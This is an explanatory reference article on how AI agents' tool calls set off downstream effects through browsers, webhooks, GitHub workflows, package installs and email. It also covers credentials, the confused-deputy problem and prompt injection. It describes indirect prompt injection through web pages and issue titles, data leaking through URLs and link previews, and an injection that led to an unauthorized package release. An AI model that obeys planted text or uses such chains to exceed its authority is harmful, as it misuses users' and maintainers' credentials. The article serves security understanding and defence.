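# Side effects of AI agents' tool calls through browsing and remote code

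## Tool calls, credentials and prompt injection

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, for example to search the web, open a page, edit a file or post a comment. The model only produces text. A tool call is a structured request in that text that names a tool and its arguments, and ordinary software executes it. Even calls that seem minor can cause other programs to run. Opening a web page can make the browser run programs contained in the page, and commenting on a bug report can start a build on another machine. The agent usually gets no report of either.

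The side effects of tool calls become a security problem because agents act with the permissions of a user or the company that operates them while reading text that strangers wrote. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page or a bug report can sometimes steer the agent's next call, which runs with those permissions. Most of the technology involved is ordinary web and software infrastructure that is older than language models.

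### The agent loop

The developer of an agent first gives the model each tool's name, a sentence or two on its purpose, and a schema that lists its arguments and their types. These descriptions are ordinary text. OpenAI explains in its guide to function calling that its system inserts them into the system message, which holds the standing instructions at the start of the conversation. The agent then runs in a loop.

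1. The model reads its context, meaning all the text so far: the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and any earlier results.
2. It emits either an answer or a tool call.
3. Software outside the model takes the tool name and the arguments out of the call and executes it.
4. That software adds the result to the context.
5. The model reads the longer context and continues, until it produces an answer and no further call.

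The example in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* is a call to a tool named `get_weather`, with San Francisco as the location and Celsius as the unit. The string "15 degrees" is added to the context as the result. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". It receives the tool's schema and whatever the executing software returned, but never the code behind the tool.

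The result of a tool call can contain very little information about what the tool did. Anthropic's format makes the content of a result optional, so a tool can change something and return nothing. OpenAI's sample code includes an email function that returns only the status "sent", although it just prints the message to the screen. The function is a placeholder for developers to replace, but it shows that a return value is whatever the tool's programmer chose to report. From the word "sent", a model cannot tell whether the mail was delivered, or whether it set off a forwarding rule and three automatic replies. The model could make a second call to check the outbox, but that result would also be limited to what the outbox tool's programmer chose to report.

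*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) represents a tool as an input schema, an output object and possible side effects on the environment. The agent loop passes the schema and the output to the model, so the model receives information about side effects only if some output includes it.

An agent differs from a conventional script mainly in that nobody writes the sequence of calls in advance. The model chooses the tools and their arguments at run time, so two runs on similar input can make different calls, as Wu and colleagues note. The developer's own software does not always execute these calls. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and web fetching, on its own servers. One request from an application can trigger several searches before any response comes back, so the application typically receives information about the calls only after they have run.

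### Direct and downstream effects

The direct effect of a tool call is the change the tool itself makes, such as adding a comment to a bug report. A downstream effect is a change that other software or people make because of the call. For example, the comment might start a build that emails the team. The reach of a call is the call together with everything it triggers, directly or indirectly. The result added to the model's context normally covers at most the direct effect.

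Better tool descriptions close only part of this gap. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it deals with outside systems. The protocol's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports that many servers ship without the hints and warns that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. The specification therefore treats a tool without hints as risky on all four counts, and requires software to distrust hints from servers it has no reason to trust. Even an accurate hint describes only a single tool, so it can't cover what a build server does after the comment is posted.

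The mechanisms that carry downstream effects are ones that any web developer would recognise.

A web request is a message that a browser or other program sends to a server to fetch or submit something. It consists of a method (by convention, GET for fetching and POST for submitting), a path on the server, and headers, which are lines of extra information such as stored cookies. The server returns a page or data, and may also do anything else its owner programmed, from logging the visit to changing a record. Because the path can contain text, a request to read a page also sends information to whoever runs the server.

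A page script is a program, nearly always written in JavaScript, that is included in a web page and run by the browser. Scripts draw menus and check forms, but they can also send further web requests without anyone clicking. Mozilla's *Using HTTP cookies* explains that they can read and set cookies, unless the server has blocked scripts from accessing a cookie. Whether an agent's tool call runs scripts depends on the tool. A tool that only downloads a page's text doesn't run them, while one that drives a real browser runs them as it would for a person. Either way, the model usually gets back text or a screenshot, without a list of any requests the scripts sent.

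A webhook is a standing arrangement for one system to notify another. On GitHub, for example, programmers keep code in shared project folders called repositories. A repository's owner can give GitHub an address and pick certain events, such as someone adding code. When one occurs, GitHub sends a web request with data about it to that address, and the server there does whatever its owner has set it up to do. GitHub's *About webhooks* lists uses ranging from posting a message in Slack to deploying code on a production server. Whoever caused the event may not know that the webhook exists.

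A continuous-integration workflow is a scripted sequence of jobs that automatically builds and tests code when somebody changes it. GitHub's service for this is GitHub Actions. A file in the repository lists the events that start the workflow and the jobs to run, and each job runs its steps on a runner, a server that either GitHub or the repository's owner provides. Besides code changes, a workflow can start on a timer or when somebody opens an issue (a bug report or request that other people can discuss). Workflows can also do things other than build and test code, and GitHub gives the example of one that adds labels to every new issue.

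### Where the agent's authority comes from

A language model has no permissions of its own. The software that executes its tool calls holds credentials and attaches them to the requests it sends. Credentials are data that servers accept as proof of who is making a request.

In a browser, the credential is usually a session cookie. When a person signs in, the server sends back a cookie containing a session ID, which the browser stores and returns with later requests to the same site. As long as the ID remains valid, the server treats those requests as that person's. Nothing in the exchange records whether a person or an agent clicked. W3C, the web's standards body, describes cookies as traditionally following the ambient authority model, in which the permission applies to every request within the cookie's scope without the request specifying which permission it relies on.

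Mozilla describes a default browser rule that withholds a site's cookies when a different site's embedded content sends the request, but sends them when the user navigates to the cookie's own site, even from a link elsewhere. The rule protects people from pages that send requests without their knowledge. It protects a browser agent much less, because such an agent loads and operates web pages, often inside the user's logged-in browser, and the cookies are sent each time it navigates to a site.

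Access tokens are strings that a service issues to a program so that it can act for a user or an organisation, generally within set limits and for a set time. GitHub creates one, the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, at the start of every workflow job. Its permissions are limited to the repository that holds the workflow, and it expires when the job finishes, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. These limits are sensible, but they do not control how a program combines the actions it is allowed to take. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives the example of a token that permits both reading documents and sending email. The token's permissions would not prevent a program from emailing a confidential document to an outsider.

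An API key is a secret string that identifies an account or a program to a service. Keys often stay valid for months. The developer stores the key where the agent's software can read it. Anyone who obtains the key can typically use it until the owner revokes it.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that puts instructions into the text a model reads, so that the model follows them instead of, or in addition to, the developer's or user's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants them in content that an agent will read later, such as a web page, an email or an issue title, and needs no access to the agent.

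The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022, when Willison proposed it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He was describing examples Riley Goodside had posted the day before, in which a sentence to be translated contained a different instruction and the model followed it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications they had built on GPT-4.

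Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old weakness of websites. A site that pastes a visitor's input into a database command lets the visitor add their own commands. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the command and the input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Willison hoped language models could have the same separation, with one slot for instructions and another for data. One GPT-3 model already had two such slots, but injections in the data slot still worked. By April 2023 he had added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the architecture of the time.

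*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why language models are vulnerable to prompt injection. A database engine processes commands and data differently, but a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's web page as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next one. Applications do label the parts. Anthropic's format, for instance, delivers a tool's result inside a message with the user's role, in a block marked as a tool result. But the model processes the label as part of the same sequence. Training can make it more likely to treat the labelled text only as data, but no separate mechanism enforces this.

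So the boundary is a matter of degree. David C accepts that training and marking make attacks harder, but doubts that they will ever stop them entirely, as parameterised queries can stop SQL injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security research, a confused deputy is a program with authority that a party without that authority can manipulate. His argument is based on how current models work, and a different architecture could overturn it.

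How much an injection can accomplish depends on the tools and credentials available to the agent. Muruaga bases a security design on the observation that an agent with no channel for outside communication cannot send documents out, whatever text enters its context. This is true almost by definition for tool calls, but it doesn't cover what the agent tells the user. Greshake and colleagues describe injections that make a chatbot misreport a document, hide sources or recommend a scam site, and the chatbot needs no permission for these beyond answering the user.

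### Two running examples

A user asks a browser agent to summarize a long article open in the browser. Greshake and colleagues tested an early version of this case with the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. The sidebar could read the current page, and they found that instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

The user wants a paragraph of text and has not asked the agent to send, buy or change anything. But the agent can open other pages, click, and fill in and submit forms, in a browser that holds session cookies for the user's mail and perhaps for a bank or an employer. The user wrote only one sentence of the agent's context. Most of the rest may come from strangers, including the site's owner, commenters, advertisers and anyone else whose words the page displays.

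Data theft becomes possible when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside, a combination Willison calls the lethal trifecta. According to Model Context Protocol, the risk depends on all the tools in a session, since users mix tools from several sources. A logged-in browser has all three capabilities without any other tool.

The other example is an agent that sorts incoming issues in a code repository. The project's maintainers set it up as an agentic workflow, a workflow in which one step runs a language-model agent. When someone opens an issue, GitHub starts the workflow, and the agent reads the title and body and calls tools to label the issue and perhaps post a short reply. It acts with the credentials the maintainers have given the job, which include at least a token that can edit issues. Some maintainers also let the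 agent run commands on the runner, where it may be able to access other secrets. On a public repository, practically anyone with an account can open an issue and so write text that the agent reads.

An attacker who files an issue also decides when the agent runs, because filing it both delivers the text and starts the agent without a maintainer's involvement, whereas text planted in an article has no effect until somebody asks for a summary. Labelling scripts predate language models, and a carefully written one that looks for keywords in the title can at worst apply the wrong label. When a model does the labelling, the title enters the same context as the maintainers' instructions, so at worst an attacker could get the agent to do anything its tools and token allow.

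## How one tool call sets off further events

When the issue-sorting agent adds a label, GitHub records a new event, which may start other workflows in the repository. Whether they start depends on settings outside the agent's context, including the kind of token the labelling job used. Browsers, package managers and mail servers also react to calls according to preset rules, most of which predate agents.

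### Opening a web page

An agent that summarizes an article can load it with a plain text fetch or a full browser. The text fetch requests the page's address, follows any redirects, extracts the text and stops, while the browser does more.

1. It sends a GET request for the address and attaches the cookies it holds for that site.
2. The server may reply with a redirect, a response that gives another address instead of a page. The browser requests the new address without asking anyone, and may pass through several sites before it reaches a page.
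3. The browser requests the images, fonts, style sheets and scripts that the page lists, often from other companies' servers.
4. It runs the scripts. Within the browser's limits on contacting other sites, they can send requests with any method and load more scripts.
5. The scripts can continue for as long as the page stays open. One might send a request every few seconds, and another only when the visitor scrolls.

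The agent then receives text or a screenshot, which may contain the same article that the plain fetch returned.

Scripts that run when a page is rendered can send requests to change data on a server. According to http.dev's *HTTP Methods*, which cites Google's search relations team, such scripts cause Google's search crawlers to send PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests, which usually mean replace, modify and remove. These three methods, together with HEAD and OPTIONS, account for under 1.5% of the crawlers' requests. Crawlers normally visit without anyone's login, but in a logged-in browser, a script's requests to its own site carry the user's session cookie.

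Fetching a page without running its scripts still sends the requested address to the server. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log these addresses. If an address contains private data, the site's owner therefore receives that data as soon as any program loads the address, perhaps in the background as an embedded image. Redirects make the destination hard to check because a link to a well-known site can forward the request to an attacker's server.

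### Safe methods in the HTTP standard

Under HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use to communicate, reading is supposed to be harmless. RFC 9110 (2022), the current standard, calls a request method safe if its defined meaning is essentially read-only. The client (the browser or other program sending the request) "does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the server. GET is safe, but POST, PUT and DELETE are not.

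Because of this rule, search engines can safely follow every link they find, and browsers can safely load pages in advance. The standard also recommends that browsers present unsafe actions differently from safe ones, so that users can notice an unsafe action before requesting it.

RFC 9110's definition of a safe request covers only what the client asks for, and a server can do other things as well. In one of the standard's examples, clicking an advertisement is a safe request that often charges the advertiser's account. In another, a server logs every request until its storage fills up and it fails. Under the standard, the client isn't accountable for behaviour it did not request, and the site's owner must disable an unsafe action, such as deleting a page, when a GET request asks for it. But the protocol doesn't enforce the owner's duty. The server's programmer decides what code runs for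 each address, and a browser can't tell whether a GET request deleted something.

The standard also defines a method as idempotent if sending the same request several times is meant to have the same effect as sending it once. GET, PUT and DELETE are idempotent, so a program can repeat them automatically after a lost connection. It should not repeat a POST unless it knows that repetition is harmless or that the first request never took effect. If an agent's comment tool times out, for example, the comment may already be on the page, and a second attempt would notify everyone again.

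Some sites deliberately break the safe-method rule for convenience, so that one click on an email link does everything. An unsubscribe link may take the reader off a mailing list as soon as any program opens it. Mail software that fetched these links automatically has unsubscribed people by accident. RFC 8058, a 2017 email standard, addresses this by having the mail program send a POST request when the reader chooses to unsubscribe. A one-click login link contains a single-use code, and opening the link uses up the code and signs in the browser that made the request. Researchers have built an attack that uses login links against a deployed agent. Even without an attacker, an agent that opens every link in an inbox to write a better summary could unsubscribe its user from several lists and use up a login code.

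### The Google Web Accelerator

The same problem arose in 2005 with a much simpler program. Google's newly released Web Accelerator loaded the links on a page in advance so that they would open faster if the user clicked them. *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* (Willison, 2005) described reports that it was doing this inside password-protected applications, which could amount to clicking every "delete this" link. Confirmation prompts did not help, because a script shows the prompt when somebody clicks the link, and the Accelerator requested the address without a click.

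Developers disagreed about who was at fault. On a W3C mailing list, Sivonen argued that links with side effects were wrong under the HTTP standard of the time, and that Google could follow them without being responsible for the results. He wrote that people expect a link to retrieve something and a button to do something, so a delete action belongs behind a button. Willison pointed out that the standard's wording was only that GET requests SHOULD NOT take actions other than retrieval. In internet standards, SHOULD NOT allows exceptions, unlike MUST NOT. The current standard uses the stricter wording for the site owner's duty.

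It is unclear how much data people lost. In *Google Web Accelerator Debate*, Shiflett, who wrote a handbook on HTTP, objected that every example he had seen had a query string in its address, was vulnerable to cross-site request forgery, or both. The Accelerator did not load addresses with a query string, the part after a question mark, in advance. In cross-site request forgery, another website makes a visitor's browser send the request. Sites vulnerable to this already had a security hole before Google released the Accelerator.

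Like the Accelerator, a browser agent follows links inside a logged-in session, but it can also press buttons and submit forms. Sivonen's remedy of moving the action from a link to a button would have stopped the Accelerator, but it doesn't stop an agent, which can send POST requests as easily as a person can.

### Commenting on an issue and pushing code

When an agent comments on a GitHub issue, GitHub stores the comment and returns its details to the tool. The agent usually receives nothing else. GitHub also notifies the people who subscribe to the issue, many of them by email, and sends a web request to each webhook that the repository's owner has set up for comments. It then starts a run of each workflow whose file lists the comment event and whose conditions match. Each run has its own jobs, runners and credentials.

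GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* lists more than 30 events that can start a workflow. They include pushing code (uploading changes to the repository) and publishing a release, but also actions that look trivial, such as editing a wiki page, renaming a label or starring the repository (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark). By default, a workflow set to run on comment events starts whenever a comment is created, edited or deleted. An agent that posts a mistaken comment and then deletes it can therefore start the same workflows twice.

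One call can also count as several events. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* describes a workflow that starts whenever someone opens or labels an issue. If a user opens an issue with two labels, GitHub starts three runs, one for the new issue and one for each label.

A comment on GitHub can start only workflows whose files are on the repository's default branch, the main version of the code, while a push can also start workflows whose files exist only on the branch that received it. So an agent whose credential allows it to edit workflow files can push a new workflow and start it in a single call. Maintainers can limit push workflows to certain branches or files, so that a change to the documentation doesn't start the test suite. But the workflow runs despite the file filter if a push contains more than 1,000 commits (saved changes) or if GitHub takes too long to compare the files.

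An agent inside a workflow can cause further actions without making a tool call. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, describe a simplified version of an issue labeller from OpenAI's `codex` repository. The first job gives an agent the issue's title and body and asks it to choose labels. The agent's final message becomes the job's output, and a second job, an ordinary script, extracts the labels from it and applies them to the issue. Because the workflow uses the agent's answer as data for a command, an issue author who can influence the answer can also influence the command's arguments.

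### Blocked runs and required approvals

A GitHub workflow that posts a comment whenever somebody comments would trigger itself endlessly. To prevent such loops, GitHub generally doesn't start new workflows from events that a job causes using its automatic credential, `GITHUB_TOKEN`. For example, if a job pushes code with this token, the repository's push workflows do not run.

As of August 2026, GitHub documents two exceptions. Dispatch events, which a person or program creates to start a workflow, always start a run. When a job uses the token to open, update or reopen a pull request (a proposed code change for maintainers to review), GitHub creates the runs but holds them until a person with write access approves them. The documentation for Enterprise Server 3.20, an edition of GitHub that companies host themselves, lists only the dispatch exception.

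The block doesn't apply to other credentials. GitHub illustrates this with two nearly identical workflows that add the label "triage" to every new issue. The one that uses `GITHUB_TOKEN` starts no further workflows, while the one that uses a personal access token, which a user creates and stores as a secret, starts every workflow set to run when a label is added. A personal token or the token of a GitHub App (an integration with its own identity) also removes the approval step for pull requests. A maintainer who switches to one of these tokens because the automatic one doesn't trigger the tests also changes what every later call in that job can set off. The agent's tool description and the tool's result would probably look the same before and after the switch.

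A GitHub workflow can start when another workflow runs, and such a chain can extend at most three levels beyond the first workflow. Within that limit, a later workflow can still have secrets and write permissions that the earlier one lacked. GitHub presents this as useful when a deliberately restricted workflow has to hand over to a privileged one, but warns that running untrusted code in the later workflow can expose those privileges.

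Outside contributors usually propose changes by opening a pull request from a fork, which is their own copy of the repository. When such a pull request starts an ordinary workflow, GitHub withholds the repository's secrets and makes the automatic token read-only. A maintainer may also have to approve the run if the contributor is new to the project. Filing or commenting on an issue involves no fork, so these rules do not restrict workflows started that way. In the running example, the stranger who files an issue can start the labelling agent without approval, unless the maintainers have added their own check.

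GitHub applies a similar approval rule to its own coding agent, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), Copilot counts as an outside contributor when it opens a pull request or pushes changes to one, and workflows don't run until a person approves them. In March 2026, GitHub added a setting that lets repository administrators skip this step, because waiting for approval delays test results. GitHub warns that this setting may give unreviewed code written by Copilot write access to the repository or access to its secrets. When approval is required, GitHub advises reviewers to check changes to workflow files especially closely.

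The rule depends on GitHub recognising Copilot as the author. If another company's agent pushes with a developer's personal token, GitHub attributes the push to the developer and starts the push workflows at once. Approval is also one of the main proposed defences against manipulated agents, but here it only delays the workflows and does not affect the notifications and webhooks that the same pull request sets off.

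### Installing packages and building projects

Most programs use packages, which are bundles of reusable code. When an agent installs a package, the package manager also downloads any others that the package depends on. A single short command in the agent's transcript may therefore bring in code by hundreds of authors.

Some of that code can run before the project uses it. With npm, the most common package manager for JavaScript, a package can declare scripts that run before, during or after installation. Some are legitimate, such as those that compile a component for the user's machine. But npm runs each script with the permissions of whoever ran the install command. A script in a package five levels down the dependency tree can generally read the same files and environment variables as the agent's own commands, including API keys stored there, and it can open network connections.

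Package managers differ in what code they run during installation. Python's pip runs no package code when it installs a wheel, a format that is ready to copy into place, but it runs the package's build code when only source is available. Since version 10, pnpm, an alternative to npm, has skipped dependencies' install scripts unless the project allows them, and npm can also be set to ignore scripts. An untrusted package can still do harm under these settings, because its main code runs when the project starts or its tests load it.

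Building or testing a project raises the same issue, because build files and tests are programs. When an agent downloads a repository and runs its build command to check whether the code compiles, it executes instructions that the repository's authors wrote. Wu and colleagues describe a user asking an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs it. Each step fits the request, but together they lead the agent to run code from a stranger's web page.

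The consequences are larger on a build server, where the caller may have permission to publish software. GitHub's `pull_request_target` event runs a workflow in the trusted context of the main repository so that the workflow can label or comment on an outsider's pull request. GitHub advises against using this event for workflows that need to build or run the outsider's code, because a build could steal secrets or plant altered files in a cache, which later runs reuse to save time. Cache poisoning was one step in the Cline case, in which, according to Wang and colleagues, a prompt injection in an issue led to an unauthorized package release.

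The agent receives a log of what the scripts printed and an exit code, a number that indicates whether the command succeeded. An install script can copy a key to another server, print nothing, and return an exit code of zero, which indicates success.

### Sending a message

An email tool normally reports success once the sender's mail server accepts the message. That server still has to pass it to each recipient's server, which may reject it minutes or hours later. If the recipient's server accepts it, a filter may scan the message and open its links. Rules set by the recipient may then file the message, forward it to a colleague or pass it to a support system that creates a ticket. If the address belongs to a mailing list, the list server sends a copy to every member.

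Some of these programs send replies, such as out-of-office messages, which arrive in the user's inbox, where the agent may read them during its next task. Two automatic responders could answer each other indefinitely, so email has a header that marks a message as automatic, and a properly built responder doesn't reply to messages that have it. This resembles GitHub's treatment of `GITHUB_TOKEN`, except that the header works only if the sender sets it and the receiving program checks for it. An agent that sends email through a person's normal account may well not set the header, and other programs would then treat its messages as if a person had sent them.

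When someone posts a link in a chat service, the service's server often requests the address to get a title and picture for a preview, before anyone in the channel has clicked. The request carries the service's own credentials or none, rather than the user's cookies. This limits what the request can do on most sites, but the site still receives the full address. If an attacker has persuaded an agent to post a link with private data in the address, the preview request alone delivers the data. The request can also trigger a one-click link, because the code in the address supplies whatever permission the site requires.

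### The reach of a call

One definition covers all these chains. The reach R(c) of a tool call c is the set containing c, everything c triggers, everything those events trigger, and so on until nothing new appears. This notation is specific to this reference.

The events set off by one tool call can multiply quickly. In an invented example, an agent comments on an issue with 40 subscribers, in a repository with two workflows that new comments trigger. One workflow runs tests and posts the results as a second comment.

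| Event | Number |
|---|---|
| Notifications of the first comment | 40 |
| Workflow runs | 2 |
| Second comment | 1 |
| Notifications of the second comment | 40 |
| **Downstream events** | **83** |

The reach has 84 members, since it includes the original call. The agent receives confirmation of one of them.

The count stops at 83 because the second comment starts no workflows, as happens when the workflow posts it with `GITHUB_TOKEN`. With a personal access token, the second comment starts both workflows again, one of them posts a third comment, and the cycle repeats. Every comment that starts the workflows adds 43 events: 40 notifications, two runs and the next comment. If the n-th comment is the first that starts no workflows, the total is 43(n − 1) + 40, or 83 events for two comments, 126 for three and 427 for ten. If every comment starts them, the reach is infinite in theory, but in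 practice a usage limit or a maintainer would stop the cycle. GitHub's limit of three levels would not stop it, because that limit applies to workflows started by other workflows, and these are started by comments.

The total for the same comment would be larger if each job or webhook delivery were counted as a separate event. The total is also a poor measure of harm, because eighty unwanted emails are a nuisance but a single workflow run that deploys broken code could take a service offline.

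Human reactions make the boundary even less certain. If a subscriber reads the notification and merges a pull request because of it, the merge is a downstream effect, but nobody could have predicted it from a rule. The agent's own next call also needs a convention. Wu and colleagues study chains in which an agent passes one tool's output to another, choosing each call separately. It is clearer to give each such call its own reach, and to include an agent's later actions in an earlier call's reach only when that call started the agent, as a comment can start an agentic workflow.

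An agent can sometimes predict some of the events a tool call will trigger. Workflow files are stored in the repository, so an agent with read access could check which workflows start when someone comments. But generally only administrators can see webhook settings, and only the recipient of an email can see their own mail rules. The events a call would trigger can also change between the check and the call, if a maintainer adds a workflow or another person subscribes.

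### Tool labels in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol defines four hints that developers can use to label a tool, for example as read-only or destructive. The destructive label matters only for tools that modify their environment, and it marks those that may delete or overwrite things rather than only add them. The open-world label marks a tool that may interact with outside entities, such as a web search, rather than one with a closed domain, such as the agent's own memory store.

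A tool that posts comments to a repository could accurately be labeled "not destructive", because it only adds a comment. The label would still be accurate if the comment started a workflow that deleted a test database. The tool's author knows what the tool's code does, but the repository's maintainers decide what a comment triggers, and the author may have published the tool before that repository existed.

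The read-only label has the same weakness even for tools that only fetch pages. A tool's author can reasonably apply it to a tool that sends only GET requests, assuming that every site the tool contacts follows the safe-method rule. But if the agent opens a one-click unsubscribe link, the site responds to the GET request by removing the user from a mailing list. The label records the author's claim about the tool and gives little information about what the contacted system does. The open-world label at least shows that other systems are involved, but it has the same value for a search on a public encyclopedia and a visit to a page that an attacker controls.

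### Common calls compared

The table sets out what typically happens with each kind of call. Individual products and settings vary.

| Call | What returns to the agent | What else may run | Under whose authority | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a page as text | Page text | Redirects; the server's code for that address | The fetching tool's, usually without the user's login | The site already has the address; other changes depend on the site |
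| Open a page in the user's browser | Text or a screenshot | Redirects, embedded content, scripts and their requests | The user's, on every site that receives their cookies | As for a text fetch, but scripts may have made more changes |
| Comment on an issue | The comment's details | Notifications, webhooks, workflows | The agent's token for the comment; each workflow's own token and secrets for its run | The agent can delete the comment but not the emails, and deletion can start workflows |
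| Push code | Confirmation of the push | Notifications, webhooks, workflows, including new ones on the branch | The agent's token for the push; each workflow's own token and secrets for its run | A later push can restore the code, but not undo a release or deployment |
| Install a package or build a project | Log and exit code | Install scripts, build scripts and tests | The account that runs the command | Removing the package leaves the scripts' other changes in place |
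| Send an email | Acceptance by the sender's mail server | Link scanners, forwarding rules, automatic replies, ticket systems | The user's for the message; each recipient's for their own rules | Generally not after delivery |
| Post a link in a chat | The message's details | Notifications, bots, a preview request to the link's address | The user's or the agent's for the message; the chat service's for the preview | The agent can delete the message, but not the preview request |

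## The confused deputy, from compilers to AI agents

When an agent's comment starts a workflow, the workflow runs with its own token and secrets, which may permit far more than the agent's token does. Long before language models existed, operating-system designers encountered programs that act on a person's request with permissions that person lacks. Such a program is a confused deputy if the person can direct those permissions at a target of their choosing.

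### The Tymshare compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy's account of an event about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He calls the story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

Tymshare kept a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, in a directory called SYSX. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file called STAT in SYSX. So that it could write there, Tymshare gave it a permission called home files license, which let a program write to files in its own directory.

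SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the billing information.

1. A user learned the name of BILL and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
2. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file with that name for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had home files license, and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing information, which Tymshare lost.

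Hardy considers several checks the compiler could have made and finds none satisfactory. It could have refused to write outside the user's directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused to write to SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could have refused to write to BILL in particular, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the compiler would have needed an update whenever a new one appeared.

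The output code was correct until Tymshare granted the license for the statistics. To foresee the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The operating system's rules were also getting harder to follow. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for a program to open a file, they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

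The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the license. It was supposed to use the user's authority for the debugging output and the license for the statistics, but it couldn't specify which to use because a request to open a file contained only the file's name. The operating system approved the request if any of the compiler's permissions covered it. This is ambient authority, and it effectively lets whoever supplies the name decide which permission the program uses.

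Tymshare's first remedy was a new system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use. A request to open BILL on the user's authority then failed, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and programs also had permissions that did not concern files.

A narrower permission would not have solved the problem either. Suppose the operating system had kept a list of permitted writers for each file, and the compiler had been on the list for STAT only. BILL would have been safe, but a user could still have named STAT as the output file and overwritten the statistics. Tymshare couldn't remove that permission, because the compiler needed it. Hardy reminds readers who want to avoid capabilities that STAT needs protection too. Giving a program only the permissions it needs limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but the program can still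 misuse those permissions.

A capability is an unforgeable token that both names an object and grants the right to act on it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability to STAT, and the user supplies a capability to the output file. The user has no capability to BILL, so knowing its name isn't enough to make the compiler write to it. The compiler uses its own capability to write the statistics and the user's to write the debugging output, without checking any names. Unix programs can do something similar by accepting a file that the caller has already opened.

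Hardy had an interest in this conclusion, since he worked for Key Logic, the company behind the capability-based operating system KeyKOS. But *Capability Myths Demolished*, a comparison of security models by other researchers, concludes that pure capability systems are much better than access control lists at avoiding confused deputies.

However, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved in *On Access Control, Capabilities, Their Equivalence, and Confused Deputy Attacks* that capabilities cannot prevent every confused-deputy attack. An attack might still succeed, for example, if a program holds capabilities to two files of its own and chooses between them according to the user's input, because the user can then influence which file it changes without naming either.

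According to a post in the online discussion *Confused deputy*, a deputy is safe if it refers to objects only by capabilities. The post adds that many ordinary programs don't meet this condition, although most of them are probably not vulnerable. A typical AI agent is far from meeting it. The model writes email addresses, account numbers and file paths as text, and the software that executes the call looks up the object by name and acts on it with stored credentials. The Tymshare operating system handled the name BILL the same way.

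### Cross-site request forgery

Cross-site request forgery turns a browser into a confused deputy, with the user's cookies as the authority. For example, a bank might transfer money whenever it receives a form with a recipient and an amount, and check only the session cookie. A customer who is signed in visits an attacker's page, where a script makes the browser submit such a form to the bank. If the browser attaches cookies based on a request's destination, regardless of which page caused it, the bank receives a valid session ID and makes the transfer.

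A browser agent that follows planted text has much the same structure.

| | Tymshare compiler | Cross-site request forgery | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy | Compiler | Browser | Agent and its browser |
| Authority it misuses | Home files license | The user's session cookie | The user's session cookies |
| Who chooses the target | The user who runs the compiler | The author of another site's page | The author of text the agent reads |
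| Form the choice takes | A file name | A web address and form fields | Any text in the model's context |
| What the receiving system checks | Whether the compiler may write in SYSX | Whether the session is valid | Whether the session is valid |

Websites can defend well against the browser attack by putting an unpredictable value in each of their own forms and rejecting any submission without it. Another site's page normally can't read that value, so it can't produce a valid request. The value works somewhat like a capability, since the request has to contain its own evidence of permission. Browsers also help by default, withholding cookies from many requests that other sites cause.

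These defences separate requests that start on the site's own pages from requests that start elsewhere. They do little against a manipulated agent, because the agent opens the bank's real page and fills in the form there. Its submission includes the cookie and the correct value, even if a comment under a newspaper article prompted the transfer.

### The narrow and broad uses of the term

Researchers who write about AI agents use "confused deputy" for two different situations. In the narrow use, a user asks for something that the user may not access but the agent may. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define it with a permission relation, a set of ordered pairs. The pair (a, b) belongs to the set if a may access or influence b. If P stands for this set, an agent that accesses a target for an authenticated user is a confused deputy when

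(user, target) ∉ P and (agent, target) ∈ P.

In their example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee doesn't have permission to read the human-resources database, but the agent does, because it also performs administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, the employee sees data they could not have accessed directly. The request contains no hidden instructions, and the employee may not know that it is forbidden.

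Siu and colleagues classify this as a failure of source authorization, their requirement that instructions come from authenticated sources. But the employee is authenticated, so the request meets that requirement as their formula states it. The request instead fails data isolation, which requires that the source of the information in a tool call have permission to send it to the call's destination. A login check would let the salary request through, so the system also has to check what the logged-in employee is allowed to access.

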